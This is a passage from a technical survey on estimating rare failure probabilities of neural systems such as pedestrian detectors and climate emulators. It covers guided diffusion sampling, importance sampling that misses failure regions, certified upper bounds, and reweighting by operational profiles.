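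A small error of this kind has a larger relative effect on rarer events. Suppose the steps make the standard deviation of a standard normal quantity 1% too large. The probability of exceeding 2, about one in 44, rises by 5%. The probability of exceeding 4, about one in 32,000, rises by 18%, and that of exceeding 4.75, about one in a million, rises by 26%. The relative error grows roughly with the square of the distance from the centre because the normal density falls exponentially with that square.

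In the mixture test, Subedi and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of steps, the bias generally grew as events became rarer. For the threshold of 10, one common sampler overestimated the probability by 17% with 50 steps, 3.7% with 200 and 0.75% with 1,000. Spacing the steps differently turned the overestimates into underestimates. The bias was roughly proportional to one divided by the number of steps, so a tester can estimate the remaining bias by doubling the steps. The estimated probability changes by about that amount, provided random error is small enough not to hide the change.

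More steps don't correct errors in the network itself. The trained model exceeded the threshold of 7 about 4% too often and the threshold of 10 about 23% too often.

If the test images come from a 200-step sampler, the failure rate under that sampler has no discretisation bias. But the rate may change with a faster sampler, so a report should state the sampler and the number of steps, just as it should state the truncation setting for StyleGAN.

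DireSMC also restricts the choice of sampler, because its step weights require fresh noise at every step and a mean that depends on a single evaluation of the network. Deterministic samplers and several more elaborate ones don't meet these conditions. A tester whose generator uses one of them would have to change the sampler, which may change the failure rate.

### Computing the weight from the finished image

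In *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) generate a guided weather map with a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise along the way. They then trace the map back to starting noise twice, once with guidance and once without, and add up how much each path compresses or spreads out nearby points. These totals are used to calculate the map's density under the guided and unguided models, and the ratio of the two densities is the map's weight.

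The study applied the method to tropical cyclones near Miami in September. Full-strength guidance put a cyclone in nearly every map, but the weights varied so much that the study reduced the guidance to a tenth of that strength. In 4,677 maps from each model, the guided model produced 38 cyclones under the strictest definition, and the unguided model produced six. The relative uncertainty was 34% with guidance and 41% without.

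This small gain required 33 times as much computing time per sample. With the same computing time, plain counting would have reached a relative uncertainty of about 7%. Manshausen and colleagues acknowledge that drawing more unguided samples is currently more efficient, but expect guided sampling to compare better for rarer events and with faster density calculations.

Subedi and colleagues compared the two methods on their mixture. With equal numbers of particles, Manshausen and colleagues' method was slightly more precise than DireSMC without resampling, but it needed about 3.5 times as many function evaluations per particle. At the highest threshold, with equal computation, its relative error was 35%, compared with 8% for DireSMC with resampling and Markov chain moves.

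The method has another source of bias, because a coarse step back towards noise does not exactly undo the step that produced the image. With ideal guidance and 50 steps, it overestimated the probability by 156%, while DireSMC underestimated it by 2%. With weaker guidance, closer to what Manshausen and colleagues used, the overestimate was 43% at 50 steps and 4% at 500. The developers of a competing method ran this test on a two-dimensional problem, so the numbers may differ for weather maps.

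Manshausen and colleagues made a comparison that the DireSMC study lacks, checking their cyclone frequencies against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. They found agreement at every threshold they tried, after replacing the emulator's published network weights with averages of those weights over training. Two versions of the same generator can therefore give noticeably different frequencies for a rare event.

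### From a joint event to a region failure rate

If a prompt or class label defines the region, the tester can keep it fixed and run DireSMC as described to get the region failure rate pᵢ directly.

If the region depends on what the image shows, the tester first estimates the probability that an image both belongs to the region and causes a failure. Dividing by the latent share gives

pᵢ = P(failure and region i) / vᵢ.

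An estimated latent share adds its own uncertainty, as in ordinary importance sampling. For a very rare region, the tester can estimate the share with a second guided run.

The same calculation can be done on real output from the climate test, with dryness defining the region and extreme heat counting as the failure. In the rarest case, the region has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the joint probability is 1.39 × 10⁻⁵, so about 14% of such dry Julys in the emulator are also extremely hot.

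The guidance should account for the correlation between the two conditions. When Subedi and colleagues used a reward that treated heat and dryness as independent, the relative error for the rarest event was 31%. A reward that included their correlation reduced the error to 8% but took about 1.6 times the computing time. Darkness and detector failure are probably correlated too, so the choice of reward also matters for night/rain.

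The weights also have to keep their absolute size. If a tester avoids tracking the chain by treating the guided images as samples from the final tilted distribution and rescaling their weights to add up to one, the estimate can be far too high. Subedi and colleagues tested this rescaling with exact samples from a tilted distribution, for an event with probability 0.0069. Even with 25,000 samples, the estimate was 0.198, about 29 times the true value. Tilted samples almost never include the ordinary outcomes that make up most of the original distribution, so they can't be used to estimate how large that part is. When the scaling constant was known, 100 samples gave the answer to within 1%.

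### When failure means a neural network's mistake

The look-ahead reward has a simple formula for a region's average temperature because that average is a linear function of the weather map. A detector's confidence is a nonlinear function of the pixels, so it needs an approximation. Subedi and colleagues derive one by treating the function as linear near the predicted final image. Applying it to a detector requires computing gradients through both the detector and the diffusion network at every step.

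The theorem still applies if the tester runs the real detector on every finished image and uses its pass or fail result. The approximation then affects only the variance, which could still be large. Early predictions of the finished image are blurry, and a detector trained on sharp photographs may respond to them erratically. Manshausen and colleagues avoided this by using a cyclone classifier trained on weather maps at every noise level, but their weights still varied too much under strong guidance. They also found that guiding with the classifier and then judging cyclones by wind speed added uncertainty. DireSMC's published tests cover thresholds on coordinates and regional averages, so its large speed-ups may not carry over to image classifiers.

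As with splitting, pushing samples towards low confidence can produce images without a recognisable pedestrian. If people reject some of the failing images, the tester should subtract the weights of those images rather than their number, because one image with a large weight can affect the estimate more than a hundred others.

### Does the generator need to be faithful?

Khandait and colleagues use guided diffusion to search for failures of control systems. Their method, DiffTilt, trains a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and the resulting behaviour, such as steering commands and a vehicle's path. A second network learns from the simulations run so far to score how close a pair is to failure. DiffTilt uses this score to guide the diffusion model as it generates a set of candidate pairs, then runs one candidate's input in the real simulator.

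The claim that the generator need not be faithful holds for the validity of each failure, because the simulator computes the true path instead of using the generated one.

A poor generator can still prevent the search from finding anything. On six tractor-trailer tasks, DiffTilt succeeded in all ten runs of every task when its diffusion model had 4,000 training examples. With 500 examples, it never succeeded on two tasks and succeeded only once or twice in ten runs on two others. DiffTilt also never succeeded on two of four gear-change requirements, but Khandait and colleagues attribute this to a score that stays flat across many different inputs and so gives the guidance no direction.

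The claim fails for estimating rates. Suppose a type of dangerous input makes up one in 1,000 real inputs but only one in 10,000 generated inputs. DiffTilt could find it and the simulator would confirm that it is dangerous, but even a perfectly weighted estimate of its frequency would be ten times too low. Khandait and colleagues warn that stronger tilting can magnify differences between the model and the true distribution.

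DiffTilt's runs also don't provide an estimate of the failure probability under the generator's distribution, because the scoring network changes after every simulation, the method selects one candidate from many, and it stops at the first failure. To estimate that probability, a tester could freeze the scoring network after the search, draw a new population with step weights, and run the real system on every result. However, this would require most of the simulator runs that DiffTilt avoids.

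### Training a diffusion model on failures

A diffusion model can also learn to produce failures without guidance. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) does this for a simulated car that crosses an intersection while another vehicle approaches. The model generates a sequence of 23 sensor errors that should lead to a collision. Because collisions are rare, training begins with ordinary sensor errors. In each round, the model generates new sequences, the simulator measures how close the vehicles came, and the model trains on the tenth of the sequences that brought them closest. The distance cutoff for this tenth moves towards zero as training continues.

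The study measures what share of the sequences cause collisions, how realistic the sequences are, and how much of the variety of real failures they cover. The researchers separately estimated the probability of a collision under the original sensor noise by simply counting collisions in simulations, which took three weeks on a computer cluster. For a vehicle approaching from the south, 707 million simulations produced 1,028 collisions, a rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁶. For a vehicle approaching from the north, the rate was 7.57 × 10⁻⁴. The researchers chose the noise level to produce enough failures, so these rates describe the test problem and not a real car.

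A tester could use such a model to estimate the probability of a collision, because the original sensor noise has a known density. They could weight each generated error sequence using the general formula in Subedi and colleagues' appendix. The weight is the sequence's density under the original sensor noise, multiplied by the densities of the diffusion steps that would turn it back into noise, and divided by the density of the chain that generated it. The weighted fraction of collisions would be an unbiased estimate, even though the model never learned how common collisions are. The driving study doesn't test this, and the weights might vary too much for it to be practical.

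## When a failure region is missed and the estimate is too low

An unbiased estimator can be far too low in a typical run, as the two-particle splitting example showed. This also happens in importance sampling when some failures lie where the proposal almost never samples. The usual diagnostics don't reveal the problem because they use only the failures the tester found.

### Failures on the other side

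Suppose the detector in the one-dimensional example also fails when z is below −4. By symmetry, the failure probability doubles to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The tester doesn't know about these failures and keeps the normal proposal centred at 4. Only about one draw in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ from that proposal falls below −4. A run of 450 draws therefore gives about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, yet the estimated relative error is still 10% and the effective sample size is still 82. Further runs give similar results.

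The estimator is still unbiased because a draw below −4 would have a weight of at least e²⁴, or 26 billion. One such draw among 450 would raise the estimated probability above 50 million. Because the true variance includes these draws, this proposal is far worse than plain counting.

| Proposal | Chance that 450 draws reach a failure below −4 | Draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Latent density (plain counting) | 1.4% | 1.6 million |
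| Normal centred at 4 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| 90% centred at 4, 10% latent density | 0.14% | 7.9 million |
| 90% centred at 4, 10% normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 | 98% | 10,500 |
| Half centred at 4, half centred at −4 | nearly 100% | 450 |

The defensive mixture described earlier doesn't solve the problem in a short run. If the latent density has a 10% share of the mixture, only about 45 of the 450 draws come from it, and they will almost certainly miss the second group too. The estimate is then still half the true value, and the reported relative error is still small.

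The tester can still use draws from the latent density to put an upper bound on the missed probability. Suppose the tester decides beforehand that the proposal covers positive z, and then m independent draws from the latent density include no failure at negative z. The missed probability is then at most 3/m with 95% confidence. Ruling out a missed group as large as this one takes about 95,000 draws. That is a large number, but the bound requires no assumption about the shape of the failure set or the severity score.

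The broad normal component does much better in one dimension. But with 512 coordinates, nearly all standard normal vectors lie about 22.6 from the origin, and tripling the standard deviation moves the draws out to about 68. The generator wasn't trained on such vectors, so the images may be meaningless. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses heavy-tailed components for the same purpose. In a two-dimensional test with three failure regions, light-tailed proposals missed the third region and gave biased estimates. Heavy-tailed proposals were more likely to find it, but weren't guaranteed to.

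### How adaptive methods lose a region

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the two-sided example, and *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the work. In the general version, failures occur above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred at γ. The estimator's true relative variance grows exponentially with γ. But a run of ordinary size gives an estimate close to the probability of the failures above γ alone, and the relative error measured from its samples stays small.

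The estimate can be far less than half the true value. With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, failures below −3 are 43 times as common as those above 4, so an estimate that misses the failures below −3 is too low by a factor of 44.

Arief and colleagues argue that both cross-entropy and splitting can miss a failure region and underestimate the failure probability. Cross-entropy may use a family of proposals with too few components to cover every failure region, or its fitting may not converge to the right ones. They knew of no proof that splitting remains efficient once the analysis includes the Markov chain moves.

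A misleading severity score alone can make a splitting run miss a failure region. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) uses a test function with two standard normal coordinates. The system fails when the first coordinate exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5, and the first case accounts for 99% of the failure probability. But the score rises early along the second coordinate and late along the first. At one intermediate threshold, the surviving samples have either a second coordinate above 2 or a first coordinate above 3.7. Only about one in 210 has a first coordinate above 3.7, so a splitting run with 1,000 particles would have about five on the way to the main failure region. If all five are lost, the estimate is about 110 times too low.

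Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran sequential importance sampling 100 times on this function, and the estimates formed two clusters, depending on whether the run had reached the main region. They note that the average may be acceptable, but that the estimates vary too much for the method to be practical. Here, repeating the run exposes the problem. In their second test function, a dip in the score separates the origin from the most likely failures, and a search from a random starting point is very unlikely to reach those failures. Repeated runs could then agree on a wrong answer. This happened in the F-16 test, though probably for other reasons.

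### Dominating points

The table's last proposal works because it has a component for each group of failures. Dominating points make this idea precise. For a standard normal latent density, they are failing points chosen so that every failure x satisfies

a · (x − a) ≥ 0

for at least one dominating point a. The set must also be minimal, so that removing any point breaks the condition. Geometrically, each dominating point is the most likely failure in its part of the space, and the failures it accounts for lie beyond a flat boundary through it. In the two-sided example, the dominating points are 4 and −4.

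This condition limits the importance weights. For a normal proposal centred at a, the weight formula given earlier can be rewritten as

w(x) = exp(−‖a‖²/2) · exp(−a · (x − a)),

and the second factor is at most 1 for every failure beyond a's boundary. A mixture with one component per dominating point therefore keeps the weight of every failure small. If the tester leaves one point out, failures near it can have enormous weights, like the 26 billion above.

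### An upper bound from a learned failure set

A tester who doesn't know the failure set can't list its dominating points. Deep-PrAE, the method in both papers by Arief and colleagues, replaces the failure set with a larger one that a computer can analyse:

1. Collect passing and failing samples by any method, even a cross-entropy run that missed a region.
2. For every passing sample, mark the whole box between that sample and the origin as safe.
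3. Train a neural network to separate passes from failures, then shift its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the marked boxes.
4. Treat everything else as failure, and find all the dominating points of that larger set by solving a series of optimisation problems.
5. Estimate the larger set's probability by importance sampling, with one component per dominating point and the network in place of the real system.

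The second step is valid only if the failure set is orthogonally monotone, meaning that moving a failing input further from the origin in any coordinate never makes it pass. If a box then contained a failure, its outer corner would also fail, but the tester saw that corner pass. So the boxes contain no failures, the larger set contains all of them, and its probability is an upper bound on P.

Deep-PrAE guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate is at least (1 − ε)P, where P is the true failure probability. Arief and colleagues call this a relaxed efficiency certificate. The tester chooses ε and δ, and the number of samples needed grows only as a power of log(1/P). The certificate does not limit how far the estimate can exceed P. A poor network makes the bound looser but still valid.

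The first experiment has two random inputs and two dominating points, with probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. With 30,000 samples, cross-entropy with a single normal distribution found one dominating point and gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a reported relative error below 5%. Splitting was 30 to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with two components performed well, but a tester would have to know that two were enough. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true value, even though it started from samples produced by the failing single-component version of cross-entropy. Arief and colleagues also tried using the boxes directly, without the network, and got valid bounds, but the upper bound was up to 100 times looser than Deep-PrAE's.

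In the extension's second experiment, failure means leaving a five-dimensional ball, so every point on the surface is a dominating point. At a true probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, cross-entropy estimates were too low even with 25, 50 or 75 components, and their relative errors were again small enough to make the estimates look reliable. Deep-PrAE used 49 to 153 dominating points and gave valid upper bounds. In a third experiment, on a ten-step random walk, its upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value.

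The driving experiment is closest to a real safety test, but its evidence is weaker. A simulated car follows another whose driver changes speed at random 15 times in a minute, and a crash counts as a failure. Plain counting found no crashes in 10,000 runs, so there was no reference probability to compare the estimates with. Arief and colleagues infer that splitting and single-component cross-entropy gave estimates that were too low, since two other methods gave higher values. Those two methods could also underestimate the probability. In one setting, Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the boxes alone.

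### Do the assumptions hold in a latent space?

Deep-PrAE requires a known input distribution, and a standard normal latent density is known exactly. The assumption that the failure region is monotone is much harder to defend, because a learned latent coordinate has no direction that runs from safe to dangerous. In the car-following test, by contrast, harder braking by the car in front plausibly makes a crash more likely at every step. Arief and colleagues support the assumption for that test with plots of pairs of inputs, which cover five of the 15 dimensions.

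Suppose one latent coordinate moves the scene from noon through dusk to night, and the detector fails between 1 and 2 because the sun is low. A night image at 3 passes, so Deep-PrAE, which assumes that the failure set is monotone, marks everything from 0 to 3 as safe, including the dusk failures. Its upper bound on the failure probability then omits those failures and can be too low. Rotating the latent space would leave the standard normal density unchanged but could make a monotone failure set non-monotone. Ordinary generator training does not favour axes along which the failure set is monotone.

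The boxes would also rule out almost nothing in high dimension, so the upper bound would be close to 1. With 512 coordinates, the chance that one latent vector lies inside another's box is 1 in 2⁵¹², even when their coordinates have matching signs.

Arief and colleagues suggest training a mapping to a latent space in which failures are monotone. This may be feasible for generators with a few meaningful inputs, such as the lane-marker generator of Serrano and colleagues. Testing cannot prove monotonicity, but a single pair of tests can disprove it if one image fails and another passes despite being more extreme in every coordinate.

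### Searching from many starting points

Kinnear and DiazDelaO's method needs no monotone shape. It runs a series of short searches, each with one Markov chain that climbs towards higher severity. After each search, it rules out the area around the endpoint so that later searches look elsewhere. It decides whether two points belong to the same group by testing the point halfway between them. If the severity score there is lower than at both ends, a valley separates the two points and the method puts them in different groups. It then starts longer chains from the failures it found, fits a mixture to them and computes a weighted estimate from fresh samples.

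On the two functions described above, the searches found every group of failures, and most of the final samples landed near the most likely failures. Kinnear and DiazDelaO describe the initial search as a heuristic, so it isn't guaranteed to find every group. It assumes a standard normal input and a severity score that leads at least some searches to each important group.

The halfway test may also mislead in a large latent space. With 512 coordinates, two independent vectors each lie about 22.6 from the origin, but their midpoint lies only about 16 from it. As with truncation, the midpoint's image is likely to be more typical and easier for the detector. The test could then find a valley between two failures of the same kind, which would waste tests but wouldn't by itself hide failures.

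### Modelling the whole space

Another approach fits a fast statistical model to all the tests so far and uses it to predict the outcomes of untested inputs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested point. The method chooses new tests by three rules. The first picks points where the prediction is uncertain, the second picks points that help locate the boundary between passing and failing more precisely, and the third samples from the predicted failure region. All three favour inputs that are likely in operation, though this preference fades over time for the first two.

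On a problem with two separate square failure regions and 90 tests per run, refining the boundary alone gave a relative error of 94%, since the search could keep refining the first region it found. Sampling predicted failures alone gave 22%. Exploration alone, which spreads the tests out, gave 4.4%, and all three rules together gave 3.6%, so exploration seems to account for most of the accuracy.

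Moss and colleagues also applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in simulated images. They varied the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and found 571 failures in 999 tests. They estimated the failure probability at 0.0058. At that rate, plain counting would find about six failures in the same number of tests. They had no reference value to check this estimate against.

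The exploration rule would cover the whole space given unlimited tests, but with 999 tests the accuracy depends on how well the Gaussian process fills the gaps, and a small failure region between passing tests can stay hidden. The runway estimate also comes from the Gaussian process's predictions, so importance weights can't correct its mistakes. The calculation uses a 500 by 500 grid, which is practical for two inputs, but a grid with 500 points per input is impossible for 512 inputs.

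*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to showing what a tester may conclude when a search finds no failures. The method divides a box of inputs into smaller boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process to the severity score in each. It labels a small box safe or failing once the Gaussian process predicts its status with enough confidence, and keeps dividing the undecided boxes. It continues testing the labelled boxes and reopens them if new results contradict the label. The 2023 journal version of *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues) describes the output as the probability that failures exist but remain undiscovered, which testers can use to decide whether to continue.

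The theory also bounds the failing volume that Part-X has wrongly labelled safe. The bound assumes that the severity score is smooth within subregions, that the tester knows the Gaussian process's settings, and that the first model in each box passes a validation check. A detector's confidence may be smooth enough, but in practice the tester has to estimate the settings.

The bound is also loose for small failure rates. For a box with 100 tests and a 5% error probability, the formula gives an upper bound of at least 13% on the misclassification rate, while 100 independent random tests without a failure give a bound of 3%. The theorem behind the formula concerns random samples, but Part-X chooses many of its tests by looking for likely failures. Pedrielli and colleagues also measure volume instead of probability. A tester could fix this by replacing each normal coordinate z with Φ(z), which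 makes a region's volume equal to its probability. The failures above 4 would then fill a strip only 0.00003 wide, which the search could easily miss.

### What regions add

Dividing the latent space into regions makes the tester look in places that a single search would abandon. In the two-sided example, a tester who splits the space at zero and searches each half separately will probably find both groups. The regions help even if their boundaries don't match the failures exactly. Suppose a tester divides the input space of Kinnear and DiazDelaO's first function into two regions, according to which coordinate is larger. At the same intermediate threshold, about 30% of the samples in the first region are on the way to the main failures, compared with 0.5% in the undivided space. With 1,000 particles, a splitting run would have about 300 on the way to those failures instead of five.

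A search inside a region can still miss failures. Night/rain might contain one group of failures involving umbrellas and another involving headlight glare, and a proposal fitted to the umbrella failures could miss the glare failures. The tester can check for this with plain draws from each region. Suppose importance sampling gives a failure rate of 0.0001 for a region, but 2,000 plain draws there produce three failures. If the estimate were right, three or more failures would occur only about once in 900 such checks, so the tester should suspect a missed group.

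This check can also miss small groups. If a missed group makes up one in 100,000 images in the region, 2,000 draws have only a 2% chance of including one. If none of the draws fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0015. Dividing the region further helps only if a new boundary happens to separate the missed group from the rest, and no division can reveal conditions that the generator can't produce. When the reported rate is far below 0.0015, the claim that nothing was missed depends on the search method's assumptions, so the report should give the plain-count bound alongside the estimate.

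## Weighting regions by how often they occur in operation

A tester who has measured the failure rate in every region can predict the overall failure rate under any mix of conditions by changing the regions' weights. Weighting by latent shares gives the failure probability for images from the generator. To predict how often a detector will fail on real roads, the tester needs operational shares, the fractions of real inputs that belong to each region.

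### Why a failure rate depends on use

Software engineers faced this question long before neural networks. A faulty program's failure rate depends on how often users supply inputs that trigger the fault. John Musa introduced the operational profile to describe how people use a program. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) summarises Musa's version as the set of a program's "run types" with their probabilities of occurrence.

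*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) explains to suppliers of the European Space Agency how to test with such a profile. The tester generates test cases at random, with the same probabilities as in actual use, so the fraction that fails estimates the failure rate in use. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini) calls this "operational" testing and contrasts it with "debug" testing, which looks for failures.

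Faults can differ greatly in how often they cause failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

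In *Partition testing does not inspire confidence* (1990), Hamlet and Taylor found that dividing the inputs into regions does little to make successful tests more convincing unless the regions closely follow the expected faults. In the running example, allocating tests by latent share also brought little benefit, reducing the variance by only about 1%. Regions are still useful here because they let the tester change the weights without repeating the tests.

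### Replacing the latent shares

Let uᵢ be the operational share of region i. The predicted failure probability in operation is

P_op = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₖpₖ = Σ uᵢpᵢ.

Suppose the cars with the pedestrian detector drive mostly in a rainy city, and often at night.

| Region | Latent share vᵢ | Operational share uᵢ | Region failure rate pᵢ | Product uᵢpᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day/clear | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
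| Day/rain | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.00015 |
| Night/clear | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.00050 |
| Night/rain | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00400 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.00469 |

The total is three times the earlier 0.00156, although the failure rate in each region is unchanged. The detector now misses one pedestrian in 213, and 85% of the misses happen in night/rain. These figures assume that real images within each region cause failures as often as generated ones do.

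Reweighting is a form of importance sampling. If the tester draws one large sample from the latent density, each failure gets the weight uᵢ/vᵢ, which is 0.67 in day/clear and 4 in night/rain. The large weight in night/rain makes the estimate less precise if few tests land there. With 10,000 tests allocated by latent share, the relative error of the operational total is about 28%. The Neyman allocation for the latent shares reduces this to 13%. The one for the operational shares puts 58% of the tests in night/rain and reduces the error to 10%. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) makes a similar point about ordinary software, where a testing policy that is optimal for one profile can do badly under another.

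Some reliability researchers prefer to report the chance of a long run without failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. If failures are independent, the detector's chance of detecting 100 pedestrians in a row is 86% under the latent shares and 62% under the operational ones.

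Their experiments also show how much a profile can matter for a language model. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. At those rates, GPT-4o would answer about 84% of questions correctly for a user whose questions are 80% of the first kind, and about 62% for a user with the opposite mix.

### Estimating the shares from field data

The tester estimates the shares by collecting images from cars in use, encoding each one as a latent vector, and counting how many vectors fall in each region. If mᵢ of M images fall in region i, the estimated share is mᵢ/M. A variational autoencoder already includes the encoder. For many other generators, the tester has to train an encoder or search for a latent vector that reproduces each image. If image content defines the regions, the tester can skip encoding and check the weather and light in field images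 the same way as in generated images.

The tester needs only the regions of these images, not correct answers for them, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes the data much easier to obtain. But the shares must use the same unit as the failure rates. The pedestrian detector's rates apply to images that contain a pedestrian, so the tester needs people or another sensor to find such images in the recordings. The fraction of driving time spent on rainy nights could be a poor substitute, because fewer people may be out walking then.

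With independent field images, the uncertainty in the shares adds a variance of

(1/M) · (Σ uᵢpᵢ² − P_op²)

to the estimated total. In the running example, 1,000 field images contribute a relative error of 5%, and 100 contribute 16%. Combined with 10,000 well-allocated tests, the overall relative errors are about 11% and 19%. If all the regions had the same failure rate, the formula would give zero, since the shares would then make no difference.

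Field images have to be independent, just as tests do. If 1,000 images come from 100 trips, and light and weather stay the same throughout each trip, the tester has only 100 independent observations of the profile. The trips also need to represent future use, since even a thousand trips in July provide little information about conditions in November.

Errors in sorting the images also affect the estimates, and more field data won't correct them. If the encoder places a tenth of the rainy-night images in night/clear, the estimated share of night/rain falls from 0.20 to 0.18 and the total from 0.00469 to 0.00433.

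An encoder also assigns latent vectors to scenes that the generator can't produce. It might place a photograph of a flooded street in day/rain, and the tester would then assign it the failure rate of ordinary rain. Testers can guard against this by decoding each latent vector, comparing the result with the photograph, and putting poor matches in a separate region that needs real tests. If this region makes up 1% of operation and nobody has tested it, its failure rate could be as high as 1. It could then add 0.01 to the total failure probability, more than twice the contribution of all other regions combined. Zhao makes the general point that weighting cannot replace observations from excluded regions.

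### Regions with few or no field images

A region can occur in operation even if no field image shows it. Suppose the generator can produce images of snowy nights, but none of 1,000 independent field images shows one. The 95% upper bound on the share of snowy nights in operation is 3/1,000, by the same rule as for tests without a failure. If tests with generated images show that the detector fails on at most 10% of snowy nights, the region adds at most 0.0003 to the total failure probability. If nobody has tested the region, it could add up to 0.003. For the bounds on the share and the failure rate to hold together with 95% confidence, the tester has to divide the permitted 5% chance of error between them.

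Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, handle empty regions with the imprecise Dirichlet model. This model starts with s imaginary observations and doesn't specify which regions they fall in. The expected share then lies between

mᵢ/(M + s) and (mᵢ + s)/(M + s).

With s = 2 and M = 1,000, a region without any field images gets an interval from 0 to 0.002. These limits don't include ordinary sampling error, so a safety bound needs a confidence interval, which is wider. For night/rain, with 200 of the 1,000 images, the limits are 0.1996 and 0.2016, while a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.175 to 0.225.

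Adding a separate bound for each empty region works for a handful of regions but becomes useless for thousands. The Good–Turing estimate gives the combined share of all the empty regions. It divides the number of regions that contain exactly one field image by M, the total number of field images. If 50 regions contain one image each and M is 1,000, about 5% of future images will fall in regions that are currently empty. This would suggest that the partition is too fine for the available data.

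### The worst case over plausible profiles

Before deployment there may be no field data. In that case, the tester can give a plausible range for each region's share of operation, based on weather records or similar products, and calculate the highest overall failure probability that these ranges allow. This takes no optimisation software. The tester first gives each region its lowest share, then distributes the remainder, starting with the region that has the highest failure rate and raising each share to its upper limit before moving to the next. Starting with the region that has the lowest failure rate gives the lowest overall failure probability instead.

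| Region | Plausible range | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day/clear | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Day/rain | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Night/clear | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Night/rain | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Failure probability | | 0.00156 | 0.00673 |

The best case happens to be the generator's own mix. For a safety claim, the tester replaces the estimated failure rates with upper bounds and orders the regions by those bounds. With no limits on the shares, the worst-case failure rate is that of the worst region, 0.02.

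Uncertainty about how often each region occurs may widen the failure estimate less than limited testing does. Tunctürk and colleagues assessed a system in which three language models read web pages about chemicals and vote on the hazard statements. They divided the chemicals into those with one hazard statement and those with several. With the share of each group fixed, the interval for the failure probability was 0.0264 wide. Letting the share of the first group vary from 0.05 to 0.35 widened it to 0.0382, so most of the width still came from the limited test evidence. The tests covered only nine chemicals, and the researchers specified the shares instead of estimating them from use.

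### A profile over thousands of small cells

Zhao and colleagues carry out the whole calculation for a partition so fine that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They choose the cell size by measuring how close inputs with different labels come to each other. For a test problem with points in a square of side 1, this gave 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide.

Most cells contain no data, so simple counts would give most of them a share of zero. Zhao and colleagues instead use kernel density estimation, so that empty cells near the data also get a share. With n data points X₁ to Xₙ in d dimensions, the estimated density at x is

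(1/(n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − Xⱼ)/h),

where K is a bump such as the normal density and h is its width. A cell's share is the density at its centre multiplied by its volume. To find the variance of that share, they draw new datasets from the original one with replacement, estimate the density for each, and measure how much the results differ.

They then test random inputs in every cell to estimate its failure rate. If a cell contains data with different labels, they set its failure rate to 1. Treating the shares and rates as independent uncertain quantities, they obtain the mean and variance of the total:

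E[P_op] = Σ E[uᵢ] E[pᵢ]

V[P_op] = Σ (E[pᵢ]² V[uᵢ] + E[uᵢ]² V[pᵢ] + V[uᵢ] V[pᵢ]).

The first term of the variance comes from the profile, the second from the tests, and the third from both together. The 97.5% upper bound is the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations.

The method rests on six assumptions:

1. All the estimated shares and failure rates are independent of each other.
2. A minimum distance separates inputs with different correct labels, and the existing data reveal it well enough.
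3. The data follow the operational profile.
4. All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same correct label.
5. The network beats random guessing in every cell.
6. Inputs are uniformly distributed within each cell.

Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt several of these assumptions. They call independence hard to justify and defend it mainly because it keeps the mathematics manageable. They expect the third assumption to fail for balanced training data, and suggest replacing such data with unlabelled records from earlier products, simulations or live operation. They concede, regarding the fifth, that people may need to label more data to find regions where the network does worse than chance.

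Assuming that the errors in the regions' shares are independent can make the bound too low when the shares come from kernel density estimates. In the square, the bump width h was 0.2, or 50 cells, so neighbouring cells take their density from almost the same data points and their errors are strongly correlated. If 300 neighbouring cells with equal failure rates share the same error, the standard deviation of their sum is about 17 times as large as it would be with independent errors. The assumption would be harmless with simple counts. An image counted in one region can't count in another, so the errors partly cancel, and ignoring this makes the variance slightly too large.

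### What the weights changed

| Data | Ordinary test error | Unweighted cell average | Weighted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Synthetic, sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
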